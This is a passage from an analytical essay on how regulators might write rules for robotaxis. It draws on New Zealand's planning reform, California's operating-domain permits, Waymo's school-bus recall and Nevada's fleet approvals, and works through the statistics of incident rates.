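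The law also lacked a useful lower limit on the effects councils had to consider. The Expert Advisory Group on Resource Management Reform's *Blueprint for resource management reform* (2025) reports that under the 1991 Act councils could ignore only trivial effects and had to consider even those that were "less than minor", including when they decided whom to involve in a case. The group blames this for risk-averse behaviour by councils, which were issuing about 40,000 consents a year. Its members were practitioners frustrated with the system, and they had three months to write a blueprint along lines the Cabinet had set, so the report is better evidence of how the system felt to use than of how much harm it prevented.

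Counsell, an economist who later served on that group, blames the implementation more than the principle. Councils made little use of charges for harm. The process was too slow and expensive for neighbours to bargain with each other. Officials also applied cost-benefit analysis poorly or left it out. A 2020 government review also concluded that the effects-based approach "was not implemented as intended".

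Parliament replaced the Act in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026), 17 regional plans will replace more than 100 planning documents, and zones and rules will be standardised across the country. The government estimates that about 45 per cent of applications, or 15,000 to 22,000 a year, could disappear. Although the old law was meant to make categories less important, councils had created more than 1,100 different zones under it, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Better planning for a better New Zealand*.

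The new system still regulates effects, but fewer of them. Under the New Zealand Government's *Planning Bill* as introduced, councils would ignore a less than minor effect unless it added to a cumulative one. The bill also excluded private views, effects that stay inside a site and harm to competing businesses. In a speech on the bill that Scoop published, the speaker named noise, vibration and shading as legitimate concerns. Councils would choose from the national zones, and a council that wanted its own rule would have to justify it in a report and face appeals. The Act's goals, according to the Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport's *Planning Act 2026* (2026), include protecting others from unreasonable effects, partly by "separating incompatible land uses", which is the old purpose of use-based zoning.

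The New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026) schedules the rest of the change: national policies follow in 2027, councils publish draft regional spatial plans in 2028, and the system becomes fully operational through 2029 and 2030. Until then, councils continue to process applications under the 1991 Act, with transitional provisions that took effect on 30 October 2026, according to Ōtorohanga District Council's *Legislation and regulation changes*. Chris Bishop, the minister in charge of the reform, lost his seat in the November election. But the three governing parties still held 67 of 131 seats on the preliminary count, according to the Straits Times' *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right* (2026), so a reversal looks unlikely.

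Anyone regulating machines can learn from how open-ended the old law was. The 1991 Act required officials to consider effects in general, case by case, and few plans relied mainly on measured limits. A performance standard for robots should have a closed list of effects, a number for each, and a level below which nobody needs permission. The expert group seems to have reached a similar view, since it wanted national performance standards that an owner could meet without applying for consent.

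### Vehicle effects that a city can measure by place

Performance is easier to measure for vehicles than for factories because vehicles carry sensors and keep logs. Some regulators, including California's, already collect operating data from the companies that run them. A city can measure at least five effects street by street.

| Effect | Possible measure | Source of data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
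| Blocking time | Minutes stopped in a traffic lane per 1,000 miles | Vehicle logs, street cameras | Telling a fault from a passenger getting in |
| Speed | Share of passes above the posted limit | Roadside radar, vehicle logs | Matching a radar reading to a company |
| Hard braking | Stops above a stated deceleration per 1,000 miles | Vehicle logs | Some hard stops prevent a collision |
| Noise | Decibels at the nearest house, at stated hours | Fixed microphone | Separating one car from other traffic |
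| Delay to buses | Extra seconds per bus on one stretch of road | Transit agency's location records | Buses run late for many reasons |

The same measure can have a different limit in each zone. A city might allow a stalled car two minutes in a bus lane and ten on a wide industrial road where other drivers can go around it. The rule depends on place, but it applies equally to a robotaxi and a delivery van that block the lane for the same time. It also has to specify when timing starts and whether stopping for an ambulance counts.

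Hard braking is the least suitable measure for a limit. A car that stops sharply for a child has done the right thing, and a company with too many hard stops could reduce the number by making its cars brake later. Speed and bus delay are better suited to limits because the city can check them with its own equipment, whereas only the operator has the data on hard braking. A city would do better to treat a cluster of hard stops at one junction as a reason to examine the junction.

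Every vehicle can meet its own limit while the fleet as a whole causes a problem. If 40 robotaxis each stop in the same bus lane for one minute at different times in an hour, they block it for 40 minutes. New Zealand's government criticized its old law partly for failing to manage such cumulative effects. Kendig describes a remedy for rural roads, in which a council works out how much traffic a road can carry and gives each landowner a proportional share. A city could similarly limit the total time a street may be blocked and divide that time among operators, though it would have to reserve some for companies that arrive later.

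A city could also charge operators for each minute a vehicle blocks a bus lane. Counsell argues that prices work best where the harm is fairly standard, as with nitrogen or carbon emissions, and work badly for one-off disputes such as a fence that spoils a view. The harm from a minute of blocked bus lane is fairly standard. An operator that pays for each minute has a reason to clear a stalled car quickly, even when the delay is well within any limit. A charge is less suitable for dangerous effects, since few cities would want to sell the right to speed past a school.

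### What a record without incidents can prove

Operators will often point to a period in which nothing went wrong. How much that proves depends on how far they drove. Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in m miles is then

P(no incidents) = e^(−rm)

If r is the incident rate per mile, setting the chance of no incidents in m miles at 5 per cent gives rm = −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. So when no incidents occur in m miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/m. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent.

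A fleet that drives 3,000 miles a day in one zone covers about 1.1 million miles a year. A year with no incidents therefore rules out incident rates above roughly 2.7 per million miles. Real fleets have incidents, and each one raises this limit.

| Incidents in the year | Observed rate per million miles | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
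| 10 | 9.1 | 15.5 |

This is good enough for blockages. A city that tolerates one serious blockage per 10,000 miles, or 100 per million, could confirm compliance after 30,000 miles without one, which this fleet drives in ten days. Even ten blockages in the year would be far below the limit.

The fleet's bound is useless for deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the U.S. road death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or 0.011 per million, about 250 times lower than the bound. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it kills no more often than the average, the fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death, which would take 249 years. Newer figures barely change this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts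 Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, a separate series, puts it at 1.12 for the first half. With these rates, the fleet would need between about 245 and 277 years.

The national average is also an imperfect benchmark for one zone, because it mixes motorways with city streets and all kinds of vehicle. Pooling a year's data from 25 cities with ten such zones each would provide enough miles for the comparison. But the pooled result would reveal little about any particular street, and it assumes that the cars in all 250 zones run much the same software.

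The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, and blockages may not be. A lost data connection could stop 30 cars at once, after a year in which none stopped. The rate can also change overnight with a software update, so miles driven on the old version are weaker evidence of how the new one will perform. A drafter can partly address these problems by requiring the operator to report miles separately for each major software version and by setting a separate limit on how many cars may stall at the same time.

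A city can usually detect a serious violation much sooner than a fleet can prove that it complies. Suppose the limit is 10 blockages per million miles. An operator exactly at the limit would expect one blockage in its first 100,000 miles, and the chance of its having ten or more is about one in nine million. If a fleet has ten, the city can act within weeks. A fleet with none over the same distance still has an upper bound of 30 per million on its blockage rate, so it has not yet proved that it complies. The rule therefore has to specify whether fleets may operate before they have proved compliance. Newcomers can start at once if operators lose access only when the data show a violation, but if they must prove compliance first, they need somewhere else to drive the first 300,000 miles.

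### Zone size and choice of measure

Because the bound depends on miles driven, drawing smaller zones weakens the evidence in each. The table shows how long a fleet would have to drive without an incident to rule out incident rates above three limits.

| Miles a day in the zone | 100 per million miles | 10 per million miles | US road death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 days | 100 days | 249 years |
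| 300 | 100 days | 2.7 years | 2,490 years |
| 30 | 2.7 years | 27 years | 24,900 years |

If a city splits one zone into ten equal ones, each has about a tenth of the data, which is too little to enforce a limit on rare events in each zone separately. But small zones let the city set different limits for a school street and the industrial road behind it. One compromise is to set rules for each small zone and pool the data when judging operators. For example, the city could set a strict blocking limit on every bus street and judge each operator on all its bus streets together. This works if the streets are similar, but it can hide one bad junction among forty good ones.

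Another option is to measure something that happens more often than crashes. Imagine a school block a tenth of a mile long that a robotaxi fleet passes 200 times a day. The fleet covers only 7,300 miles a year there, so confirming that it meets a limit of 10 crashes per million miles would take 41 years without a crash. A roadside radar would collect 200 speed readings a day, or 3,000 in 15 days. If none is above the posted limit, we can conclude with the same confidence that no more than about 0.1 per cent of passes are speeding.

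## Writing the rule as an operating-domain permit

Under a performance standard, regulators judge vehicles by their record on the street, so most of the evidence comes after the vehicles are already operating. Under an operating-domain permit, a company describes the places and conditions in which its system can drive, and a regulator decides whether the system may work there before it takes any paying customers. California adopted its current rules for these permits on 28 April 2026. The California DMV, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), described them as the most comprehensive in the country.

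### What a company submits

A robotaxi company in California must test in two stages, first with a trained driver in the car and then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit, which lets it carry the public or deliver goods for money. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles on public roads in each stage. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, gives the total before driverless deployment as 100,000 miles. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles.

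Fifty thousand miles is modest evidence. By the formula for clean records in the previous section, driving that distance without an incident rules out incident rates above about 60 per million miles. That is enough to detect a car that stalls every few thousand miles, but far too little to judge the rate of deaths. The miles must be spread throughout the intended domain, though the rules set no minimum for any one part of it. A company that applied for 18 counties with the minimum mileage could average fewer than 2,800 miles in each.

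Under the California DMV's rules, a manufacturer applying for a permit names its own operational design domain and must certify that it has designed its vehicles so that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list the common conditions its vehicles cannot handle, such as snow, fog, black ice, wet roads or construction zones, and describe what a vehicle does when it encounters one. The vehicle might hand over to a remote driver, pull out of the traffic lanes, or continue to a safe place and stop.

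The safety case has to cover functional safety (what happens when a part fails), the safety of the intended function (what happens when every part works but the design falls short), artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company describes its evidence but does not have to submit all of it. As the California DMV explained when it adopted the rules, no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company names the standards and methods it used. Two applicants can therefore present their safety in quite different terms, and the reviewers have to understand both. The department may call in outside experts to review a safety case.

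The company adds a year of operating data, including collisions, hard braking and, for driverless cars, every time one got stuck. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury and pays $3,275. Like the truck companies, it certifies that it has sent local authorities, who have no vote on the plan, a list of the roads it will use, along with the domain, the starting date, the days and hours, and a contact person.

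### The test for approval

The department has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete and another 30 to point out deficiencies. It must approve the application if the company has submitted everything and has tested enough to satisfy the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". For a driverless vehicle, it must also publish a notice and wait 30 days.

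This is by-right approval in form, but the decision is largely discretionary because one condition is that the department itself be satisfied. An official in New York, by contrast, checks a building against numbers.

Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The previous version required the company to show that its vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads", which was no more exact. The new phrase at least allows for some remaining risk, but a reviewer then needs something to compare that risk with. A robotaxi that crashes as often as the average human driver might pass if compared with the traffic already on the road, but fail if compared with a sober and attentive driver. A drafter who borrows the phrase should name the comparison, because otherwise the answer may depend on who reviews the file.

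### Road safety and passenger service

The California DMV decides whether the vehicles may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides in them. The April rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how this works for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. To carry paying passengers without a driver, a company needs a DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan has to explain how the company will help customers find the right car and get in and out safely, respond to a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle, let passengers contact it during the ride, and make all of this work for people with disabilities.

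The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's operating domain on 21 November 2025. Waymo filed its revised passenger plan in January, and the commission's staff then asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety when the service breaks down. The staff approved the plan on 14 August 2026. For almost nine months, Waymo was allowed to drive in the new areas but not to charge for driverless rides there.

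The split keeps each agency to the subject it knows. It also narrows what a member of the public can usefully raise with either agency. When San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, the staff answered that safe operation on public roads was the DMV's responsibility.

### What Waymo's permit allows

The table summarises the domain from Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). The places come from the California DMV's public list.

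| Dimension | Approved domain |
|---|---|
| Places | Mapped areas in more than 200 cities, towns and reservations, in 18 counties from Sonoma to San Diego |
| Roads | All types that ride-hailing or delivery can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speeds | All speed limits |
| Hours | All times of day and night |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |

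For a Waymo car, R(system, place, time, conditions) is "allowed" almost everywhere on the map, regardless of the hour or the kind of street. Only the snow clause depends on conditions, and it will seldom matter in San Diego. The statement does not define "widespread", so the company has to judge when the clause applies.

Waymo can also set tighter limits within the approved domain. The statement reserves its right to change the operating limits of some or all of its cars at any time, for example at certain hours, around certain road features or in bad weather. The company can close a district to its cars and reopen it the next day without asking anyone, as long as it stays within the approved domain, so residents can learn from the permit where robotaxis may go but very little about where they will be.

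A domain this broad resembles a driving licence more than a zoning district. A licence lets its holder drive on any road in the state at any hour, and the state trusts the driver to slow down in fog. But the state grants that licence only after an examiner has ridden with the driver and watched how they handle situations such as a stop sign.

### How the permit differs from a zoning district

Under an operating-domain permit, the applicant drafts the zone, whereas in Euclid the village council drew the districts and Ambler Realty had to comply with them. This makes technical sense because only the manufacturer knows in detail what its sensors and software can handle, but it also means the zone is based on the company's abilities and business plans. Whether a neighbourhood is a good place for robotaxis comes up only if the department raises it as a matter of unreasonable risk.

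A zoning district's rules apply alike to every owner in it. An operating-domain permit covers one company's system, or even particular vehicle models, so two robotaxis on the same block can have different rules. This avoids the unfairness of San Francisco's limits on delivery robots, which close the same sidewalks to good and bad machines. A company with strong evidence can get permission to use freeways at night, while a newcomer is limited to a few streets by day. Enforcement is harder, though, because a police officer who knows the district must also find out which company a car belongs to and look up its permit to tell whether it may be there.

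The boundaries are also enforced differently. A landowner can build a factory in a residential district and hope that no inspector comes, but a robotaxi is supposed to stay inside its permitted area because its maker has certified that it cannot drive itself anywhere else. The certification covers the vehicle's design, so a software fault could still let it cross the boundary, and the company's own logs would usually be the first evidence. The certification is also stricter for places than for conditions. If the vehicles cannot handle a condition, the company may instead describe how they leave autonomous mode safely. This seems right, because conditions such as fog can change during a trip but boundaries do not.

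### A domain says little about behaviour

The main weakness of the form is that a domain specifies where a system may drive but little about what it must do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) tried to supply the missing part in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. The three engineers, who work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, listed 21 "behavioural competencies" that a system must demonstrate.

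Braking is a manoeuvre, while changing lanes to get around an obstacle is a behaviour because it has a goal. That behaviour becomes a competency once the specification adds the conditions and a measure of success, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. A regulator can test only the competency, since almost any car can change lanes on some road on some day.

| Setting | Competencies | Examples |
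|---|---|---|
| Highway | 8 | Keeping a following distance, merging, responding to an emergency vehicle |
| Urban | 8 | Obeying signals, avoiding people at crosswalks, turning left across oncoming traffic |
| Hub (depots and freight yards) | 5 | Queueing, lining up with a loading bay, staying inside the geofence |

The first 20 of these examples are about driving well within a permitted area. Only the last, staying inside the geofence, is about keeping to that area, which is the only ability that California's permit explicitly requires every manufacturer to certify.

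Shinde and colleagues then combine the competencies with the features of a domain to produce test scenarios. If a city cares about all eight urban competencies in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, on four types of street, there are 8 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 192 families of scenarios, each of which can contain many cases. A domain that reads "all weather, all hours, all roads" commits somebody to testing all of these.

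They also sort measurements by who can make them. Some need no data from the vehicle, some need to know whether the automated system was engaged, and some need its full internal records. A city can make the first kind itself with a camera or radar.

The list is a sketch, presented as neither complete nor a standard of care. Freight probably shaped it, since five of the 21 entries concern depots. It has entries for emergency vehicles, stop signs and crosswalks, but none for a stopped school bus.

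### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had not done so. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that it was examining the driving system's ability to follow school bus laws.

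Waymo explained the fault that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the stop arm, the sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

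Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the whole driverless fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The places, hours and weather in which the cars could drive had not changed. The Austin cars ran under Texas law, but a California permit would have made no difference. California requires an amended permit for seven kinds of change, such as new areas, road types or hours, and a software release that alters how the car behaves is not among them.

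The fix did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the company's remote staff a query asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another car. The query was sensible but the answer was wrong, and no change to the car's driving software would have corrected it.

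In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents came after Waymo reported the fix complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, though a citation also depends on someone catching the violation. These counts also leave out the buses for which the cars stopped properly, so they don't give a failure rate.

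Restricting the operating domain helped somewhat with two other defects. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while it worked on a permanent remedy, NHTSA records show. When cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving, then began to resume it on 25 June after starting to update the software, according to its report to NHTSA. Waymo could avoid both hazards by limiting where and when its cars drove, but it could not easily do the same for school buses, which can stop on almost any residential street.

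Austin's school district proposed a cruder rule, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the roads near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they could be relied on to obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA asked the company whether it had stopped driving there at those times or planned to. A Waymo car was on an Austin street at 7:55 on a school morning in January. The restriction would have needed no software, but it would have prevented many safe trips along with the few bad ones, as use-based rules usually do.

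Time of day matters for more than buses. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. A human driver might have hit the child too, but Waymo's approved domain sets the same conditions for that street at drop-off time as at midnight. In Auburn, Washington, far slower delivery robots must stay out of school zones when children are present.

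### Whether traffic law and the safety case fill the gap

Supporters of the permit can reply that the domain is only one part of it, and that the other parts should cover behaviour. California makes the manufacturer certify that its system is designed to obey the state's traffic code and local ordinances, except where breaking a rule is necessary for safety. The manufacturer must also supply updates by the date any new traffic law takes effect. The safety case must include an argument that the system behaves safely.

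The school-bus case partly supports them. Texas law already required the cars to stop and remain stopped, and a longer description of the operating domain would not have made that duty clearer. The cars failed to carry it out, and the recall system found the fault. Repeating the traffic code in every permit would be pointless and might let a company argue that a rule missing from its permit did not apply to it.

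California has also made traffic law easier to apply to a car without a driver. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that police in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to cite. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond.

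The reply is weaker on proof. A certificate that a system is "designed to" obey the law includes no failure rate, so a company can sign it truthfully even if its next release has an undiscovered fault like Waymo's. California prescribes no list of driving tasks, so each company decides how thoroughly its safety case covers school buses. Traffic law also assumes a driver who sees the bus and decides alone, and it does not cover a car that asks a remote worker in Michigan. California's licensing and training requirements for remote staff help, but a trained person can still misread a video image.

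The problem of the undefined approval test also arises here. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles. If "unreasonable" means worse than the surrounding traffic, the robotaxi did no worse than the other five and had at least stopped first. If it means worse than the law requires, all six failed. Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. A permit should specify which comparison applies before an incident occurs.

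A drafter can close much of the gap by attaching to the domain a short list of competencies for the few behaviours that matter most in the places it covers. Shinde and colleagues describe each competency under five headings. The invented entries below show how these would work for a school bus.

| Heading | Entry for a stopped school bus |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A school bus ahead, in either direction, has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out |
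| Entry and exit | The car stops before reaching the bus, and moves only when the lights are off and the arm is in |
| What the car must detect | The bus, its lights, its stop arm, and people near the road |
| Measure | Share of encounters in which the car moves early, counted from the bus's own cameras |
| Effect of the domain | Low sun and rain make the lights harder to see; state law decides who must stop on a divided road |

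The bus on East Oltorf Street carried cameras that film cars passing its stop arms, so a school district could check this measure without the company's data. The measure also rightly counts mistakes by the car and its remote staff together, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whichever of them made the mistake.

The permit would still need to set a required number of encounters with stopped buses. As with the radar readings on a school block, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car moves early at fewer than one bus stop in 1,000. A fleet that meets 50 stopped buses a day would reach that total in 60 school days. A new company that has met only 200 would have to make up the rest on a test track or in simulation, and the permit could keep its cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day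 until it does.

A long list would repeat the problem New Zealand's councils had with effects-based rules, which required drafters to anticipate everything. Ten competencies with numbers are probably more useful than 192 scenario families that nobody has time to review. The traffic code and the safety case can cover the rest.

### Domains for other AI systems

Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an operational design domain for AI systems that manage companies. Romanova defined it, by analogy with SAE International's wording, as the conditions in which such a system is designed to function. Those conditions are mostly physical for a car, but Romanova argued that they consist largely of laws and company policies for a system that sits on a board of directors.

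Romanova suggested writing each policy in two versions, one for people and one for machines, much as a joint venture in China may have one contract with an English and a Chinese text. The machine version would state which data sources the system must consult, how often it must update them, and which tests for discrimination it must pass. Rules that companies had tried out in this way could later serve as a basis for legislation. The argument rests on an analogy with railways and airlines, which are fast but still safer than cars because they run on their own infrastructure.

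This proposal puts more into the domain than California's permit does, since a list of required tests and sources is already a rule about behaviour. The difficulty is detecting when the system has left the domain. A robotaxi can do this by comparing its position with a map, but a system that manages a company would have to recognise when a transaction falls outside the policies written for it, and lawyers often disagree about such questions.

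## Choosing how much to allow at first

A regulator can approve less than the full operating domain a company proposes. It can start with a few cars on a few streets and widen the permit later, or approve a whole county and let the company decide where to begin. Nevada took both approaches within a month in 2026.

### The limits a first permit can set

| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves open |
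|---|---|---|
| Area | Which streets, and so which hazards, the cars meet | How the cars behave on those streets |
| Fleet size | How many cars can fail at once | Where they gather; ten cars can block one junction |
| Speed | How severe a crash is, and whether cars use freeways | Low-speed harm, such as blocking an ambulance |
| Hours | Darkness, crowds and school traffic | Hazards that keep no timetable |
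| Supervision | Whether a person can step in | How quickly and how well that person does so |
| Pick-up points | Where cars stop to collect people | Where they stop to let people out, unless the rule covers that too |

A permit can also forbid fares, expire on a fixed date or require quick reports of incidents.

Speed limits work because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 45 mph has 2.25 times the energy it has at 30 mph. The drafter can either limit the car's own speed or ban it from roads posted above a certain limit. A car doing 30 mph on a 55 mph road would comply with a 45 mph limit on its own speed but violate a ban on roads posted above 45 mph. The road rule is easier to check because the signs are public.

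Fleet size matters most when the regulator reacts slowly. Suppose each car drives 150 miles a day, a hidden software fault causes 10 serious incidents per million miles, and the regulator needs 30 days to notice the fault and stop the cars. A fleet of 5,000 would drive 22.5 million miles in that time and cause about 225 incidents. Ten cars would drive 45,000 miles and have about a 64 per cent chance of causing no incidents. A small fleet limits the damage but makes the fault hard to find, because ten cars would need almost two years to drive the million miles that 5,000 would cover in less than a day and a half.

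### Ten cars on the Las Vegas Strip

Nevada divides the work much as California does. Only its Department of Motor Vehicles may regulate the driving technology (Counsel Stack, *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 482A.110*, 2026). The Nevada Transportation Authority issues the permits that companies need to carry passengers for money.

Tesla applied for one of these permits in June 2026. According to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), Tesla asked to operate up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months throughout Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, including at two airports. Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla's Vegas 'Robotaxi' fleet at 10* reported that Tesla had about 20 driverless cars operating at any one time in the entire United States.

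The Authority's interim order of 27 July allowed ten Tesla robotaxis. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) describes the terms. The cars had to stay in the Las Vegas Strip corridor, inside a mapped area subject to the Authority's approval, and could not carry passengers on roads posted above 45 mph. They could not pick anyone up within a quarter-mile of Harry Reid International Airport without the consent of the airport and other authorities. Tesla also had to mark each car "Robotaxi", tell riders beforehand that it was driverless, and provide "appropriate human supervision".

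Two of these terms show how easily a short condition can be misunderstood. Electrek and Fortune (2026) both reported the road rule as a limit on the cars' own speed, which is a different rule. "Appropriate" supervision could mean a person in the front seat or a person watching 50 cars from an office, so the drafter should state which.

Nevada's regulators did not publicly explain why they allowed ten vehicles instead of the 5,000 Tesla requested, Electrek reported. The order was probably a stopgap while the full application was pending. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had also begun under interim authority. Its first permit allowed 65 vehicles and free rides only, according to EVXL's *Tesla Asks Nevada for 5,000 Robotaxis* (2026). An amendment on 16 July 2026 allowed 100 vehicles, and Zoox began charging for rides in August.

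### The August approvals

On 20 August the Authority's commissioners unanimously approved up to 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari, an Uber subsidiary. *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla's approval replaced its interim order. Tesla's ceiling had risen 500-fold in 24 days, before the company had begun commercial rides in the city.

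The table compares the interim order, as Popa and Electrek describe it, with the terms announced in the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

| Condition | Interim order, 27 July | Approval, 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 10 | Up to 5,000 in the first 12 months |
| Area | Strip corridor, inside an approved map | Clark County, inside an approved operational design domain |
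| Roads | No passenger trips where the posted limit exceeds 45 mph | No limit announced |
| Airport | No pick-ups at or within a quarter-mile of Harry Reid without consent | No service there without the county aviation department's consent |
| Supervision | "Appropriate human supervision" | None announced |
| Incidents | Report within five working days | Report crashes and other events as the law requires |
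| Changes | New approval for more than ten cars | Prior approval to change the domain, geofence or operating parameters |

The county-wide permission still required the airport's consent and prior approval of changes, but it dropped the fleet cap and the Strip corridor. The approved domain may still contain a road limit, since the permission depends on that document. Commissioners added one term for all three companies, a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders.

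The change in reporting could matter as much as the change in fleet size. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) requires a company to report the crashes of its first six months by the end of the seventh month, and those of its first year by the end of the thirteenth. At 150 miles a day per car, a fleet of 1,000 would drive about 27 million miles in those first six months. The Authority would probably hear of a serious crash sooner, from the news or federal investigators, but before the first report it would learn little about minor crashes that might be early signs of a problem.

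### Where the number 5,000 came from

Nevada's regulations for autonomous vehicle network companies, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026), set an application fee that rises with the number of vehicles sought. The fee is $6,000 for up to 100 vehicles, $60,000 for up to 1,000 and $300,000 for up to 5,000, which is $60 a vehicle at the top of each band. The permit must state the vehicle limit that corresponds to the fee.

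So the cap in a Nevada permit shows which band the company paid for and is poor evidence of how many cars the Authority thought safe. Alvarez reports that a Tesla engineer told the commissioners the company would be "extremely happy" to reach about 2,500 vehicles in the state within a year, a number that a smaller band would have covered for half the price.

The statute also left the commissioners little room to refuse. Once the Authority finds that an applicant meets the requirements, it "shall issue" the permit within 30 days, which is close to by-right approval. The Authority's regulations also may not cover matters that belong to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A condition about human supervision or fast roads comes close to regulating the driving technology, so a court might have struck it down if the Authority had put it in a full permit.

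Taxi companies with more than 1,000 cabs objected that the three applications, for 7,000 robotaxis in total, dwarfed their industry. Nevada authorises about 3,530 taxis in Clark County. In their protest, filed in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), the companies argued that the state limits taxis because too many of them worsen congestion and service, and that a driverless car takes up as much road as one with a driver. The presiding officer denied the protest before the meeting. The congestion argument is fair, but the statute forbids the Authority to apply taxi law to robotaxi companies, so it had no obvious way to act on the argument.

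A broad first permit is safer if the regulator can shrink it quickly. Nevada's regulations let the Authority suspend any permit for up to 60 days when something may endanger the public. The statute allows revocation only for a wilful violation that endangers the public in a way unrelated to the state's law on driving technology. A faulty software release would probably be neither wilful nor unrelated to that law, which leaves the remedy to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The Authority's inspectors may check a car's markings and decals, but not whether its driving system complies with the law.

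In practice, companies have chosen their own first zones inside the county. Waymo opened to the public on 14 September with an area along the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley to Winchester, according to *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026). By 2 December, Uber was matching riders with Motional's fully driverless cars, according to *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (The Las Vegas Focal, 2026).

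A permit holder must start within 120 days of the permit's issue or lose it. This stops companies from collecting permits they do not intend to use, but it also pushes companies to start before they are ready. The regulation sets no minimum fleet, so a handful of cars would presumably be enough to keep the permit.

### Where other governments draw the line

Texas lets a company with state authorisation operate anywhere in the state from the start, and it has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. The state began requiring licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The new rules took effect on 28 May 2026 and produced the first official count of Tesla's fleet in Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by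 Waymo's* (2026) lists 42 vehicles for Tesla, almost a year after its robotaxi launch, and 577 for Waymo.

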